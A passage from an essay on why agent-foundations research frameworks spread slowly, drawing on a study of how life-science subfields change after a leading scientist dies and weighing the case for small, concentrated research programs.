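Standard terms might explain why the theorem spread, but so might its content. The theorem bears on an old dispute about whether intelligence requires internal models, and it left obvious gaps to fill. Cifuentes also worked in Altair's group, so he already had a reason to care about the question. And standard terms haven't been enough to spread Appel and Kosoy's work, even though their 2025 paper also uses the familiar language of regret.

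Employment and standard terms probably help in different ways. Salaries at Google DeepMind let the group maintain a framework for years without relying on small grants. Familiar terms make it easier for someone outside the group to improve one theorem without adopting the rest of the framework.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

If founders hold their fields back, outsiders should become more active once a founder is gone. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research.

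They used an algorithm that finds papers on similar topics to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of scientists who hadn't died. The matched scientists were of similar age, had published in the same journals in the same years, and had written papers with similar numbers of authors and citations. The two groups of subfields had been developing in parallel before the deaths, so the researchers could attribute later differences to the deaths.

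After a scientist died, their former coauthors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Most of the additional papers came from people who hadn't been active in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's main topics but drew on different and more recent work. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1 percent by citations increased by about 38 percent. The newcomers didn't publish more overall, so they probably wrote these papers instead of papers on other topics.

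The dead scientists had rarely controlled access to funding or publication directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the committees that evaluate grant applications to the main American funder, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was about 13 percent in the subfields of the more highly cited scientists, compared with 4 percent for the others. It also seemed smaller in subfields whose papers were unusually similar to one another, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

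Selection theorems are only weak evidence for the same pattern. Nayebi, an outsider, brought mathematics from a different source after Wentworth had turned to other topics, but this is a single case, and Wentworth had invited newcomers.

A more important difference is the number of outsiders ready to take over. In the life-science subfields, former coauthors accounted for only about 11 percent of the papers. For every 100 papers, the loss of a leading scientist would therefore mean about 2 fewer from coauthors and about 8 more from other people. If coauthors wrote 90 of the 100, which is probably closer to Kosoy's agenda, the same percentage changes would mean about 19 fewer from coauthors and 1 more from other people.

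Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, and suggest that leadership may change more easily where people work alone or in very small groups. Agent theorists are fewer than life scientists and often work alone rather than in laboratories. Leadership could therefore change more easily in agent theory too, but only if someone else has learned the founder's mathematics.

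### The case for a small program

The same study gives two arguments for concentrated control. In a field's early years, gatekeeping might help people build on shared assumptions and methods. The chance to shape a whole field might also encourage someone to take a large intellectual risk.

A small group can also correct its foundations more easily. Kosoy removed the monotonicity principle from her physicalism after its implications proved hard to accept. If a hundred researchers had already built on the original version, many would have had to redo their work.

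One commenter on *My research agenda in agent foundations* worried that demands for fast feedback would push researchers toward whatever is easiest to measure. The commenter wrote that Einstein noticed something strange about light at 16 but needed about ten years to turn it into a theory, and that he discussed his ideas with few people. Another commenter agreed this was a risk but thought researchers should at least try to get feedback sooner.

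The discussion of *Agent foundations* contains a similar dispute. A defender of theoretical work pointed to successes that came largely from thought, including Turing machines, information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. A critic answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists later tested and refined them, and that people forget the many elegant theories that failed. The critic's argument is a good reason to test a theory eventually, but it doesn't show that a theory needs many researchers from the beginning.

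The founders seem to want more researchers to join them. Altair hopes agent foundations will someday have as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology had, and Kosoy has been recruiting for years.

Low uptake is weak evidence that a framework is wrong. In Morgan's simulations, the success of equally good ideas varied widely depending on where they started. High uptake can be just as misleading, as the popularity of Conant and Ashby's paper on good regulators shows.

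If Altair can't eventually convince other people that he understands a concept, he takes this as a rough sign that he may still be wrong. But this test only works on people who have studied the idea, and most researchers who don't use infra-Bayesianism have probably never examined it closely enough to reject it. The greater danger of having so few readers is that mistakes like the one harfe caught may go unnoticed.
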